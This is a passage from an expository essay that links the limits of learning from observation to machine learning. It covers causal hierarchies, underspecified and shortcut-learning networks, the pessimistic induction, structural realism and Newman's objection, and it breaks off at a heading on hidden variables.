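Now suppose someone sets X to 1 by making every child play. If X causes Y, 90% of the children will be aggressive. If Y causes X, or U causes both, the intervention does not affect Y, so the figure stays at 50%. Setting Y to 1 distinguishes the remaining two models.

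| Model | Loss when predicting Y from X | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.469 bits | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.469 bits | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A common cause | 0.469 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If there is really a common cause, using the first model to predict Y after this intervention gives an average loss of 1.74 bits. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of only one bit, so the model that predicted the original data as well as possible now does worse than guessing with no information.

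Other models also fit the data. For example, X might affect Y while a hidden variable affects both. Half the children already play, and 90% of them are aggressive, so setting X to 1 changes nothing for them and they contribute 0.45 to the probability that Y is 1. The data don't show how the other half would respond, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The observations are therefore compatible with any probability between 0.45 and 0.95. An experiment could determine the answer, but a system that only observes X and Y can never narrow this range.

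### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They describe a world with a *structural causal model*, which consists of background variables with a probability distribution and a function for each observed variable. Each function computes its variable's value from background variables and other observed variables. To represent an intervention on X, they replace X's function with a constant and leave the other functions unchanged.

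We can use such a model to answer questions at three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be 1. Doing covers the probability of Y if someone sets X to 1. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

A higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches the true model at the lower level also matches it at the higher one. Facts at the lower level would then determine everything at the higher level. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of models in which any such collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being in that set.

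Observational data alone never determine what would happen under an intervention. If the observed variables are statistically dependent, one can always build a rival model in which a single hidden variable determines all of them and none affects any other. This model produces exactly the same data, but intervening on one variable in it leaves the rest unchanged. If the variables are independent, one can add a causal effect that does not show up in the data.

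Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example in which people who take a drug survive more often, even though the drug lowers survival overall. Doctors tend to prescribe it to people with high blood pressure, who in this population also have a natural resistance to a disease. Among people who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. A system that learned from the records could predict survival very well and still wrongly recommend the drug for everyone.

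Experiments do not settle counterfactuals either. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the treated patients survive and so do half the untreated patients. This could happen because the treatment does nothing to anyone, or because it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Without the treatment, a treated patient who died would still have died in the first case but would have lived in the second.

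The theorem still allows causal inference. Anyone who knows that playing the games comes before the aggression, and that nothing else affects both, can conclude from the observations that setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9. That knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the observations. In a related result, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a technical term for a negligibly small set.

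*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states that correct causal knowledge does not guarantee that a language model's causal conclusions will be right if the model has the wrong probabilities for what people observe. Low prediction error therefore matters for causal questions, though it is not enough to answer them.

Language models are trained on reports of experiments as well as passive observations, but they don't necessarily learn from the experimental data. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested language models in artificial worlds where X and Y were negatively correlated even though X increased Y. As the share of interventional data rose in six steps from zero to 100%, the models' scores for identifying the direction of the effect were 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

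### Situations an agent never enters

A system that acts can run experiments, but it sees only the results of the actions it takes. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that predictions converge under a fairly weak condition. If an agent gives some probability to every event that truly has a positive probability, and updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then its predictions about all its future observations will, with probability one, come to match the true probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent would have observed had it acted differently.

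An agent has to choose repeatedly between two slot machines. It believes that machine A pays out on 40%, 50% or 60% of plays. It thinks there is a 90% chance that machine B pays out on 30% of plays and a 10% chance that B pays out on 70%, so it expects B to pay out 34% of the time. If it always plays the machine that it expects to pay more, it will never play B. If A really pays out on 50% of plays and B on 70%, the agent's predictions about A will become as good as any predictor's, but its belief about B will stay wrong, even though it gave the truth about B some probability from the start. A more patient agent might try B a few times to find out how often it pays.

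In game theory, this can happen to several agents at once. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the *self-confirming equilibrium* in 1993. Each player acts in the best way given its beliefs, which are right about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen if players acted differently. For example, a company may stay out of a market because it wrongly expects its competitor to start a price war. Since it never enters, it never finds out that it is wrong. Similarly, someone who believes that turning down the heat at night saves nothing, as one man in Kempton's interviews did, may leave the thermostat alone and never see the lower bill that would correct the belief.

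In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove and demonstrate a limit on what a machine learning system can learn from observational data alone. If two models fit the data but disagree about the results of 40% of interventions, then the system's answers, whatever they are, will be wrong for at least 20% of interventions under at least one of the two models. More observational data cannot remove this error if the situations that would distinguish the models never occur in it.

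In one experiment, researchers trained networks to label images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determined which of the other two to look at, and the correct label depended on whether the selected digit was at least 5. High digits were close to red in every image and low ones close to green, so a rule about colour gave the same labels as a rule about shape. After training on 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit to break the link with colour, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule in 26% of cases, because they had learned the colour rule. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random colour during training, this rate fell to 3%.

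Khanzadeh and colleagues also developed a method to find which rule a network uses. It starts with a set of candidate models, repeatedly tests an intervention on which they disagree, and discards those that predict the wrong outcome. If the original set included the true model, then once the remaining candidates agree about every permitted intervention, they must all be right about those interventions. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image.

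That proviso raises Stanford's worry about unconceived alternatives on a small scale. The researchers gave some networks a route that bypassed an internal unit every candidate model relied on. The candidates all predicted the same result from changing that unit, so the method never tested it. When the method had to cover a wide range of permitted interventions, including changes to the unit, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen checks exposed 69% of these false guarantees, which is a reason to run some tests even when all current hypotheses predict the same result.

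### Free energy

Another gap opens when a system judges its beliefs by its own model. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, brains minimise a quantity called *free energy*, and many machine learning systems minimise the same quantity under other names. Let x be an observation and z its hidden cause. The agent has a *generative model* p, which gives the probability of each cause and of each observation given its cause, and it has current beliefs q about the cause. Free energy is then

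F = divergence of q(z) from p(z | x) − log p(x).

The divergence is zero when the agent's beliefs exactly match those its own generative model implies given the observation. The last term is the generative model's log loss on that observation. The formula does not include the true distribution of causes.

Minimising free energy can make an agent confident in a coin that does not exist. Suppose the coin machine contains one fair coin, but the agent's generative model has the two bent ones, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time. After the agent sees heads, its model implies a 90% chance that today's coin is the one biased towards heads. If the agent believes this, the divergence is zero and the free energy is one bit, the lowest average that any model can achieve on a fair coin. If the agent instead gave each bent coin a 50% chance, its free energy would rise to 1.74 bits.

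The philosophers Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy make this distinction in *Content and Misrepresentation in Hierarchical Generative Models* (2018). They measure misrepresentation by the divergence between an agent's approximate beliefs and those its generative model implies, a measure the agent can access. Whether the beliefs match the facts is a separate, objective matter. An agent can also lower its free energy by improving its generative model, which brings p(x) closer to the true frequencies of the observations, but many sets of hidden causes can produce the same frequencies. In some learning problems the data determine the latent variables up to a relabelling, but in the coin machine example they don't.

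### Underspecified networks

D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that these problems affect the kinds of machine learning systems that companies deploy. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They retrained networks while changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, and compared the resulting networks on *stress tests*, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way.

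Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, their average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Copies of a larger classifier trained on far more data were more accurate on both ordinary and distorted images, but their accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

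The variation matters more than the drop in accuracy because it shows that the training data were compatible with different models, and that chance determined which one each identically trained network learned. If the data had led every network to the same mistake, all the copies would fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention such a mistake in a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks help predict the labels, so the best predictor for such data would use them.

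Medical systems showed the same pattern. Ten versions of a network that detects eye disease varied more in performance on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions varied in accuracy on some skin types, but the variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one type. D'Amour and colleagues call that finding exploratory. They also fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. The versions' judgments all correlated closely with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

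Later experiments identify the rules that networks learn when the data allow more than one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, or did neither. Counting the parentheses and checking their nesting gave the same answers, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested the networks on strings with matching counts but improper nesting, such as "())(", where the third symbol has no opening parenthesis to match. Some networks accepted nearly all such strings, which means they were counting, while others rejected most of them, which means they were checking the nesting. A few single-layer networks used a cruder rule that depended only on the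 first symbol. They did not use it on strings like those in training, where it would have given many wrong answers, so no test on such strings could have revealed it. Among networks with two or three layers, the random seed helped to determine which rule a network followed.

Chance seems to affect the predictions of larger language models less. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training and then diverged. They later converged again in larger models, but never did in the smallest. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

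Close agreement between copies of a model would not show that they are accurate or that they work in the same way. Copies can share a mistake, as they would with the ink marks, and they can also reach the same result differently. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of Pythia-14M, a small language model, that were trained on the same text in the same order. They became equally good at working out the meanings of ambiguous words, but the components that mattered most for this were in different layers from one copy to another. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes disagreement about individual predictions from what it calls decision-basis multiplicity, in which networks give the same answer to the same input but rely on different features of it.

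## Successful theories that turned out false

The no-miracles argument works only if false theories rarely succeed, which can be checked against the history of science. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Laudan listed a dozen theories that were successful in their time but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose entities we still believe in, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose entities we don't. The pessimistic induction is the argument that such a record makes our present theories doubtful too.

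### Caloric and the aether

In the early nineteenth century, most scientists thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, whose particles repel one another. This repulsion explained why heat spreads from hot bodies to cold ones. They also thought that matter contains some caloric that a thermometer cannot detect, and that compressing a gas warms it by releasing this caloric.

Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton had in effect assumed that air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave passes, which makes the speed √(pressure/density). With modern values for air at 0 °C, that gives 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is 331. Laplace reasoned that the wave squeezes the air too quickly for the released caloric to escape, so the air warms and pushes back harder. His correction multiplies Newton's result by √γ,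 where γ is the ratio of air's heat capacity at constant pressure to that at constant volume. Since γ is about 1.4, the corrected speed is about 331 metres per second.

Physicists later gave up caloric. Experiments had shown that friction can produce heat without apparent limit, which is hard to explain if heat is a fluid and a body holds a fixed amount of it. By the second half of the nineteenth century, physicists understood heat as energy, largely that of moving molecules, but they kept Laplace's formula for the speed of sound.

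The optical aether was an invisible medium that supposedly filled space and carried light waves. Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a French Academy of Sciences prize in 1818. The theory implied that the centre of a round disc's shadow should be bright, because light waves from every point on the disc's edge travel the same distance to the centre and arrive in step. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, considered this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the bright spot. According to Laudan, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell later said that the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Einstein's special relativity then dispensed with the aether and all claims about its density and compressibility, though Fresnel's equations survived.

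Laudan also gives examples of theories that failed although the things they described exist. Atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it, and the theory that continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years. Meanwhile, geologists had successful theories that assumed continents stay in place. These cases count against both premises of the no-miracles argument, that true theories usually succeed and that false ones rarely do.

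### An induction or a set of counterexamples

On one reading, Laudan argues that most successful theories of the past were false, so most successful theories today are probably false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that this ignores the much better evidence for current theories, and that Laudan's examples are not a random sample. Moti Mizrahi tried to get a more representative sample by collecting 124 theories from various sources and picking 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of these, were still debating 12%, and accepted the rest. But counting accepted theories as true assumes what is in dispute. A similar survey in 1850 would have counted the aether theory, which was later abandoned, as accepted.

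Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, instead reads Laudan as arguing by contradiction. If success were a reliable sign of truth, most of today's successful theories would be true, and past theories that contradict them would be false. But many of those past theories were also successful, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. This argument doesn't predict that scientists will overturn any current theory, and it would undermine the no-miracles argument even if every current theory were true.

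Timothy Lyons likewise argues in *Scientific Realism* that the historical argument can be a valid deduction instead of an induction, because a single false but successful theory refutes the claim that all successful theories are true. Most realists, however, claim only that successful theories are usually true or approximately true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the claim that birds usually fly, which kiwis do not disprove. To refute the realists' weaker claim, one would have to know how common the exceptions are.

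### Lewis's base-rate reply

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that even a long list of successful false theories would not show that success is a poor sign of truth. Suppose true theories succeed 95% of the time and false ones 5%, rates Magnus and Callender (2004) use as an illustration in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*. If only 10 theories in 1,000 are true, about 10 true theories and 50 false ones will succeed. Successful false theories then outnumber successful true ones by about five to one, close to the ratio Laudan guessed, even though 95% of false theories fail. If half the theories were true, the same rates would make successful true theories outnumber successful false ones by 19 to 1.

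| | 10 of 1,000 theories true | 500 of 1,000 theories true |
|---|---|---|
| True and successful | 9.5 | 475 |
| False and successful | 49.5 | 25 |
| Share of successful theories that are true | 16% | 95% |

Lewis defends success as evidence of truth but does not show that a successful theory is probably true. In the first column, success raises the probability of truth from 1% to 16%, so a successful theory is still probably false. To reach the second column, a realist must also claim that true theories have become much more common. Lewis accepts this commitment, but Saatsi thinks realism shouldn't depend on how many bad theories scientists happen to produce.

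To find out how often false theories succeed, we would also need to count the false theories that failed, about 940 in the first column. Laudan's list includes none of these. Lewis suggests taking a random sample of theories known to be false and checking how many succeeded. Saatsi doubts that anyone could define the group to sample from, which might include every proposal in every journal or only those of eminent scientists. The historical record therefore doesn't show whether false theories succeed often or rarely.

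### Novel predictions, working parts and recent theories

Realists have also tried to shorten Laudan's list, for example by counting only novel predictions as success. This probably removes the crystalline spheres and the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. It does not remove the aether, because nobody had designed Fresnel's theory to produce the bright spot it predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces Peter Vickers's list of twenty cases in which false assumptions seem to have led to impressive successes. One is Niels Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionised helium from a model of the atom that physicists soon replaced.

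Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos instead divide each theory into parts. They argue that a success supports only the parts that helped to produce it, and that later theories kept those parts. Vickers argues that if an assumption contributes to a prediction only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough, the success supports only the weaker claim. For example, Laplace's assumption that heat is a fluid implies that quickly squeezed air warms up before the heat can escape. That claim is enough to derive the factor √γ, and it is still part of physics.

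Critics reply that this misrepresents the history, because Laplace and his contemporaries relied on the fluid's properties to explain why squeezing air warms it at all. The dispute continues, and *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* (Cañas 2025) argues that basic standards of historical accuracy can help settle it.

Kyle Stanford objects that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two are bound to match. Psillos answers that scientists can identify the parts that produce a theory's successes without knowing what will replace it. Einstein, for example, accepted that Newton's law of gravity explained 531 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit, and looked for another cause only for the remainder. But it isn't always this easy, since Maxwell might well have named the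 aether as the most secure part of the theory of light. Vickers's test also makes it tempting to keep replacing assumptions with weaker ones until only the mathematics is left.

Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, argues that Laudan's examples are too old to be representative. The number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries, so Fahrbach estimates that scientists have done at least 95% of all their work since 1915 and 80% since 1950. They had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before then. Fahrbach thinks it would be hard to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted and then abandoned in the past 50 to 80 years.

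Brad Wray replies that someone could have used the same argument in 1950 or in 1890 to defend theories that were later rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that those earlier scientists had less reason for confidence, because their theories were further from the truth. That may be right, but it relies on the evidence for particular theories, not on the growth of science. Florian Müller adds that progress takes more work as a field matures, so twice as many papers need not mean twice as many tests. Fahrbach also has to account for later reversals, since geologists gave up the theory of fixed continents only in the 1960s.

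Fahrbach also discusses a modern review of 49 clinical studies that had each reported that a treatment worked and been cited more than 1,000 times. Later studies that were at least as large and well designed contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects in another 16%. Because the review counted both successes and failures in a fixed group of studies, it gives a failure rate, which Laudan's list cannot.

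### A record for AI systems

Neural networks have no comparable history of rival theories. When developers replace a network with a better one, they do not usually show that the old one was wrong about the world, and often nobody knows what either network's internal states represent. The closest equivalents are networks that scored well on tests but that researchers later found were using a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but has little to do with what the network is supposed to detect.

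In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. The researchers measured how often a neural network rated a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network 1.

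A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so much of its combined score seems to have come from telling NIH and Mount Sinai images apart. Ranking images only by their source, without looking at the lungs, scored 0.861. Another network, trained to identify an image's source, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place on the patient, which shows in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify its source.

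Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They built training sets with equal numbers of patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. When both had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap clearly widened, so the higher score on familiar sources came from the shortcut rather than from a better model of disease.

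The network trained on the original images from both sources had still learned something about pneumonia. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained only on NIH or only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.725 and 0.756. This fits Kitcher and Psillos's view that a successful theory can be partly right, but the score of 0.931 didn't measure how much of the network's success came from the part that was right.

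Networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays had similar problems. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. They suggested that networks can rely on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, developers often overlook such failures because their test images come from the same source as their training images.

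Recent experiments show that networks still learn shortcuts when the data allow it. Khanzadeh and colleagues (2026) described digit classifiers that made no errors on held-out images but followed colour instead of shape. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks, some of which counted parentheses without checking their nesting. Both teams deliberately built data that either of two rules would fit, so their results show that shortcuts are possible but not how common they are in deployed systems.

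The medical cases show that a high test score doesn't guarantee an accurate model. They are much weaker evidence about how many high-scoring networks are wrong because, like Laudan's list, they are not a random sample. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in performance in three of five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals, but all five involved one disease and one network design. Tests at new hospitals can also miss shortcuts. Doctors everywhere use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so a network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

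Lewis's proposed survey would be easier to carry out for networks than for theories. Researchers could choose a random sample of high-scoring networks, test each one under new conditions, and report how many fail. Until someone does, the record supports only the conclusion that a high score is weak evidence of an accurate model when the test data come from the same sources as the training data and those sources offer an easier way to get the right answer. When Zech and colleagues removed the difference in pneumonia rates, the gap between scores at familiar and new hospitals almost disappeared.

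## The claim that success supports only structure

Since successful theories have often been wrong about what exists, some realists draw a weaker conclusion from success. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall proposed structural realism, the view that success supports a theory's account of how things are related, but not its account of their nature. Worrall wanted to keep the no-miracles argument and still allow for failures such as the aether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) traces the idea back to Henri Poincaré, who thought that abandoned theories had captured true relations between objects that will always be hidden from us.

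### Fresnel's equations

Worrall's main example is the change from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's. When light hits a pane of glass, some of it reflects and the rest passes through. Fresnel's equations give the amplitude of each part. Suppose the light arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and bends to an angle r inside the glass. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, the reflected amplitude as a fraction of the incoming one is, ignoring its sign,

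sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

For light that vibrates in that plane, the fraction is tan(i − r) / tan(i + r). When light hits ordinary glass at 45°, r is about 28° and the two fractions are 0.30 and 0.09. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light in the first case and less than 1% in the second.

Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic solid, the aether, and that the amplitude measured how far its particles moved. In Maxwell's theory, light is an oscillating electromagnetic field and the amplitude measures the field's strength. The equations are the same in both. Worrall concluded that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content".

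Some of a theory's structure can survive even when its central substance turns out not to exist. Chemists once thought that burning things release phlogiston, and later concluded that they absorb oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both theories treat burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (heating them to powder) as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse.

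Fresnel's case is unusual, because old equations more often survive only as approximations. Classical equations, for example, approximate the results of quantum mechanics for large numbers of particles. Stathis Psillos disputes Worrall's reading of the case, arguing that Fresnel's word "aether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, so Fresnel was not wrong about what exists. But Fresnel thought of the aether as an elastic solid, which behaves very differently from a field, and someone can refer to a thing while being badly mistaken about it. Worrall's proposal has one advantage over trying to pick out a theory's working parts, because it identifies the equations as the part to trust before anyone knows which theory will come next.

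Most people read Worrall as making the *epistemic* claim that things have natures of their own but we can know only their relations. James Ladyman and Steven French defend an *ontic* version, which in its crudest form holds that structure is all there is. Their main argument comes from quantum physics. Two electrons in the lowest orbit of an atom have opposite spins, but neither has a definite spin of its own, and they can share all their other properties. Nothing about either electron then distinguishes it from the other, even though there are two. French and Ladyman conclude that relations are more basic than individual objects. Critics reply that relations can't exist without things to relate. Some defenders answer that these things turn out to be further relations when physicists analyse them, while others accept the objects but deny that they have any properties apart from their relations.

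For Ladyman and French, structure also includes what would happen under other conditions. Newton used the tidal effect of gravity to explain why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth, and present-day physics keeps both that explanation and its implications for other cases. This kind of structure is worth more than a pattern in past observations but harder to establish. In the example of video games and aggression, observations alone could not reveal it.

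### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a serious problem for the epistemic version long before Worrall proposed it. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1927 that we can know the structure of the unperceived world and nothing else about it. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

Newman first explains what it means for two systems to have the same structure. In a group of four people, Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cath, Cath knows Dan and Dan knows Ann, but the other two pairs are strangers. If we draw a dot for each person and join the dots of people who know each other, we get a ring. The people and the dots have the same structure because we can match them one to one so that two dots are joined exactly when the matching people know each other. This doesn't require people to resemble dots or acquaintance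 to resemble a line.

On Russell's view, we can say only that some relation among the parts of the unperceived world has a certain structure, not what that relation is. But in the logic Russell himself used, any list of pairs counts as a relation. We can match four cups to Ann, Bob, Cath and Dan, whose acquaintance forms a ring, and list the pairs of cups whose people know each other. That list is a relation among the cups, and it also forms a ring. The same method works for any four objects and, with larger collections, for any other structure. So we learn only that there are enough cups when we are told that some relation among them forms a ring. We learn more from being told that acquaintance among the four people forms a ring, because that claim specifies the relation.

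William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that structural claims gain little content from the fact that scientific theories also describe things we can observe. They considered the philosopher Frank Ramsey's method of stating only a theory's structure, which keeps the words for observable things and replaces every other term with "some property" or "some relation". A claim about the aether, for example, becomes a claim that something plays the aether's role. The resulting statement is true as long as the theory can be made to fit all the observable facts and there are the right number of unobservable things. Structural realism then adds little to van Fraassen's view that a theory is empirically adequate, and a record of good predictions would support only the claim that more good predictions will follow.

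Newman's argument also applies to neural networks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network turns each of eight pictures into two activations, which we plot as a point on a plane. The eight points are all different and no three lie on a line. A researcher uses a probe to test whether the activations encode some yes-or-no fact, such as whether the picture shows an animal. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight pictures yes or no. An unrestricted probe can reproduce any of them, even one chosen by coin flips, by listing the right answer for each point. Its success shows only that the eight points differ, just as the ring showed only that there were enough cups. This is why Li and colleagues allow only simple probes.

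Now suppose the probe must be a straight line, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. A line can divide eight such points into two groups in 28 ways, one for each pair of points, or leave them all on the same side. Either side can be "yes" in each of these 29 divisions, so a line can produce 58 of the 256 possible labellings. If a line separates the animals from everything else, we have learned something about how the network arranges the pictures, though a line would also fit a random labelling 23% of the time.

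The restriction to a straight line rules out less when there are many activations and few pictures. With seven activations per picture instead of two, the equivalent of a straight line can generally produce all 256 labellings. The layers of large networks have thousands of activations, so a linear probe's fit to a few hundred examples is weak evidence by itself. The probe also has to give the right answers for inputs that the researcher did not use to fit it.

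### Which relations count

Newman considered whether Russell could answer the objection by allowing only "real" relations, not ones defined merely by listing pairs. He thought this restriction was too easy to satisfy. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and need a relation that holds between a and each of the others but between no other pair. "Having names from different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is not just a list. Russell could then insist on *important* relations, but if we know only which things two relations connect, we have no basis for calling one more important. Newman concluded that we must know directly what at least one relation is, such as being close together in space and time. Claims about structure then have content, but they are no longer about structure alone. Russell conceded the objection in a letter to Newman.

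Later philosophers have tried to say which relations count. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest limiting the claim to relations that are natural or causally significant. Demopoulos objects that theories can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural. We may also need to know more than structure to tell which relations are natural. Ladyman instead rejects the idea that a relation is just a list of pairs.

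Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell on different grounds, arguing that Newman's charge of triviality fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. On his account, we begin with particular relations among our perceptions and infer that the particular relations that caused them have the same structure, rather than beginning with an abstract structure and looking for something that has it. Many other relations share that structure, but the claim is only about the ones that caused our perceptions.

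All these replies add something to pure structure, and Newman's argument seems to show that something of the kind is unavoidable. Such an addition is easier to make for neural networks than for Russell's unperceived world, because researchers know which input produced which activations and so can claim more than that some matching exists. They can also commit in advance to simple probes. One reason to favour linear probes is that the next layer of a network usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily access any information that a linear probe can read. Showing that the network uses this information requires experiments that change the activations, and unrestricted maps cause similar problems in these experiments too.

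### Structure as what survives a recoding

"Structure" becomes precise once we say which recodings are allowed. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit rescales and shifts the numbers. The gap between 10 °C and 30 °C is twice the gap between 30 °C and 40 °C on both scales. But the number for 20 °C is twice the number for 10 °C only in Celsius, since the Fahrenheit figures are 68 and 50. If this recoding is allowed, the structure includes ratios of temperature gaps but not ratios of the temperatures themselves.

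Similarly, a model's internal variables are *identifiable up to a recoding* if any two models that make the same predictions differ only by a recoding of a stated kind. The data determine nearly everything about the variables if the only recodings are changes of name, but almost nothing if any recoding is possible, as with Newman's cups.

In 2001, Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved a theorem in computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies patterns in random processes. The theorem shows that the simplest models that predict a process as well as possible can differ only in the names of their states. Shalizi and Crutchfield treat two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, and call each group of equivalent histories a *causal state*. For example, a source might print 0s and 1s. After a 1 it flips a fair coin to choose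 the next digit, and after a 0 it always prints a 1. Only the last digit is needed to predict what comes next, so there are two causal states.

A predictor that remembers the last two digits would have three states (01, 11 and 10, since 00 never occurs) and would predict just as well. But 01 and 11 lead to the same predictions, so we can merge them without losing accuracy. Recording the current state then takes an average of 0.92 bits instead of 1.58.

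The proof generalises this example. A predictor that does as well as possible given the whole history cannot put two histories with different futures into one state, because it would then have to give them the same prediction. Each of its states must therefore lie within a single causal state. The smallest such predictor does not split any causal state, so its states are the causal states under other names. The theorem assumes discrete observations, a source whose statistics do not change over time, and an ideal predictor that has the exact probabilities. The theorem avoids Newman's objection because it specifies which histories belong together, and we can observe the histories.

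A network that predicts perfectly must track every distinction that matters for the future, at least by the time it computes its output. It may also track distinctions that don't matter, since ordinary training does not require the smallest set of states. Researchers have looked for closely related states in transformer activations.

Despite their name, causal states need not correspond to the physical causes of the data. The machine that picks one of two bent coins every morning has a single causal state, because no history helps to predict the next flip, and so does a machine with one fair coin. If the two-coin machine instead has only a 10% chance of swapping coins each morning, a predictor that starts with no information about which coin is inside should give heads a probability of 50% on the first day, 76% after one head, 80% after two and 81% after three. The probability keeps rising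 by smaller amounts with each further head, so this machine has infinitely many causal states despite having only two coins. Perfect prediction determines what an observer should expect, and this can have a different structure from the machine.

### Hidden variables

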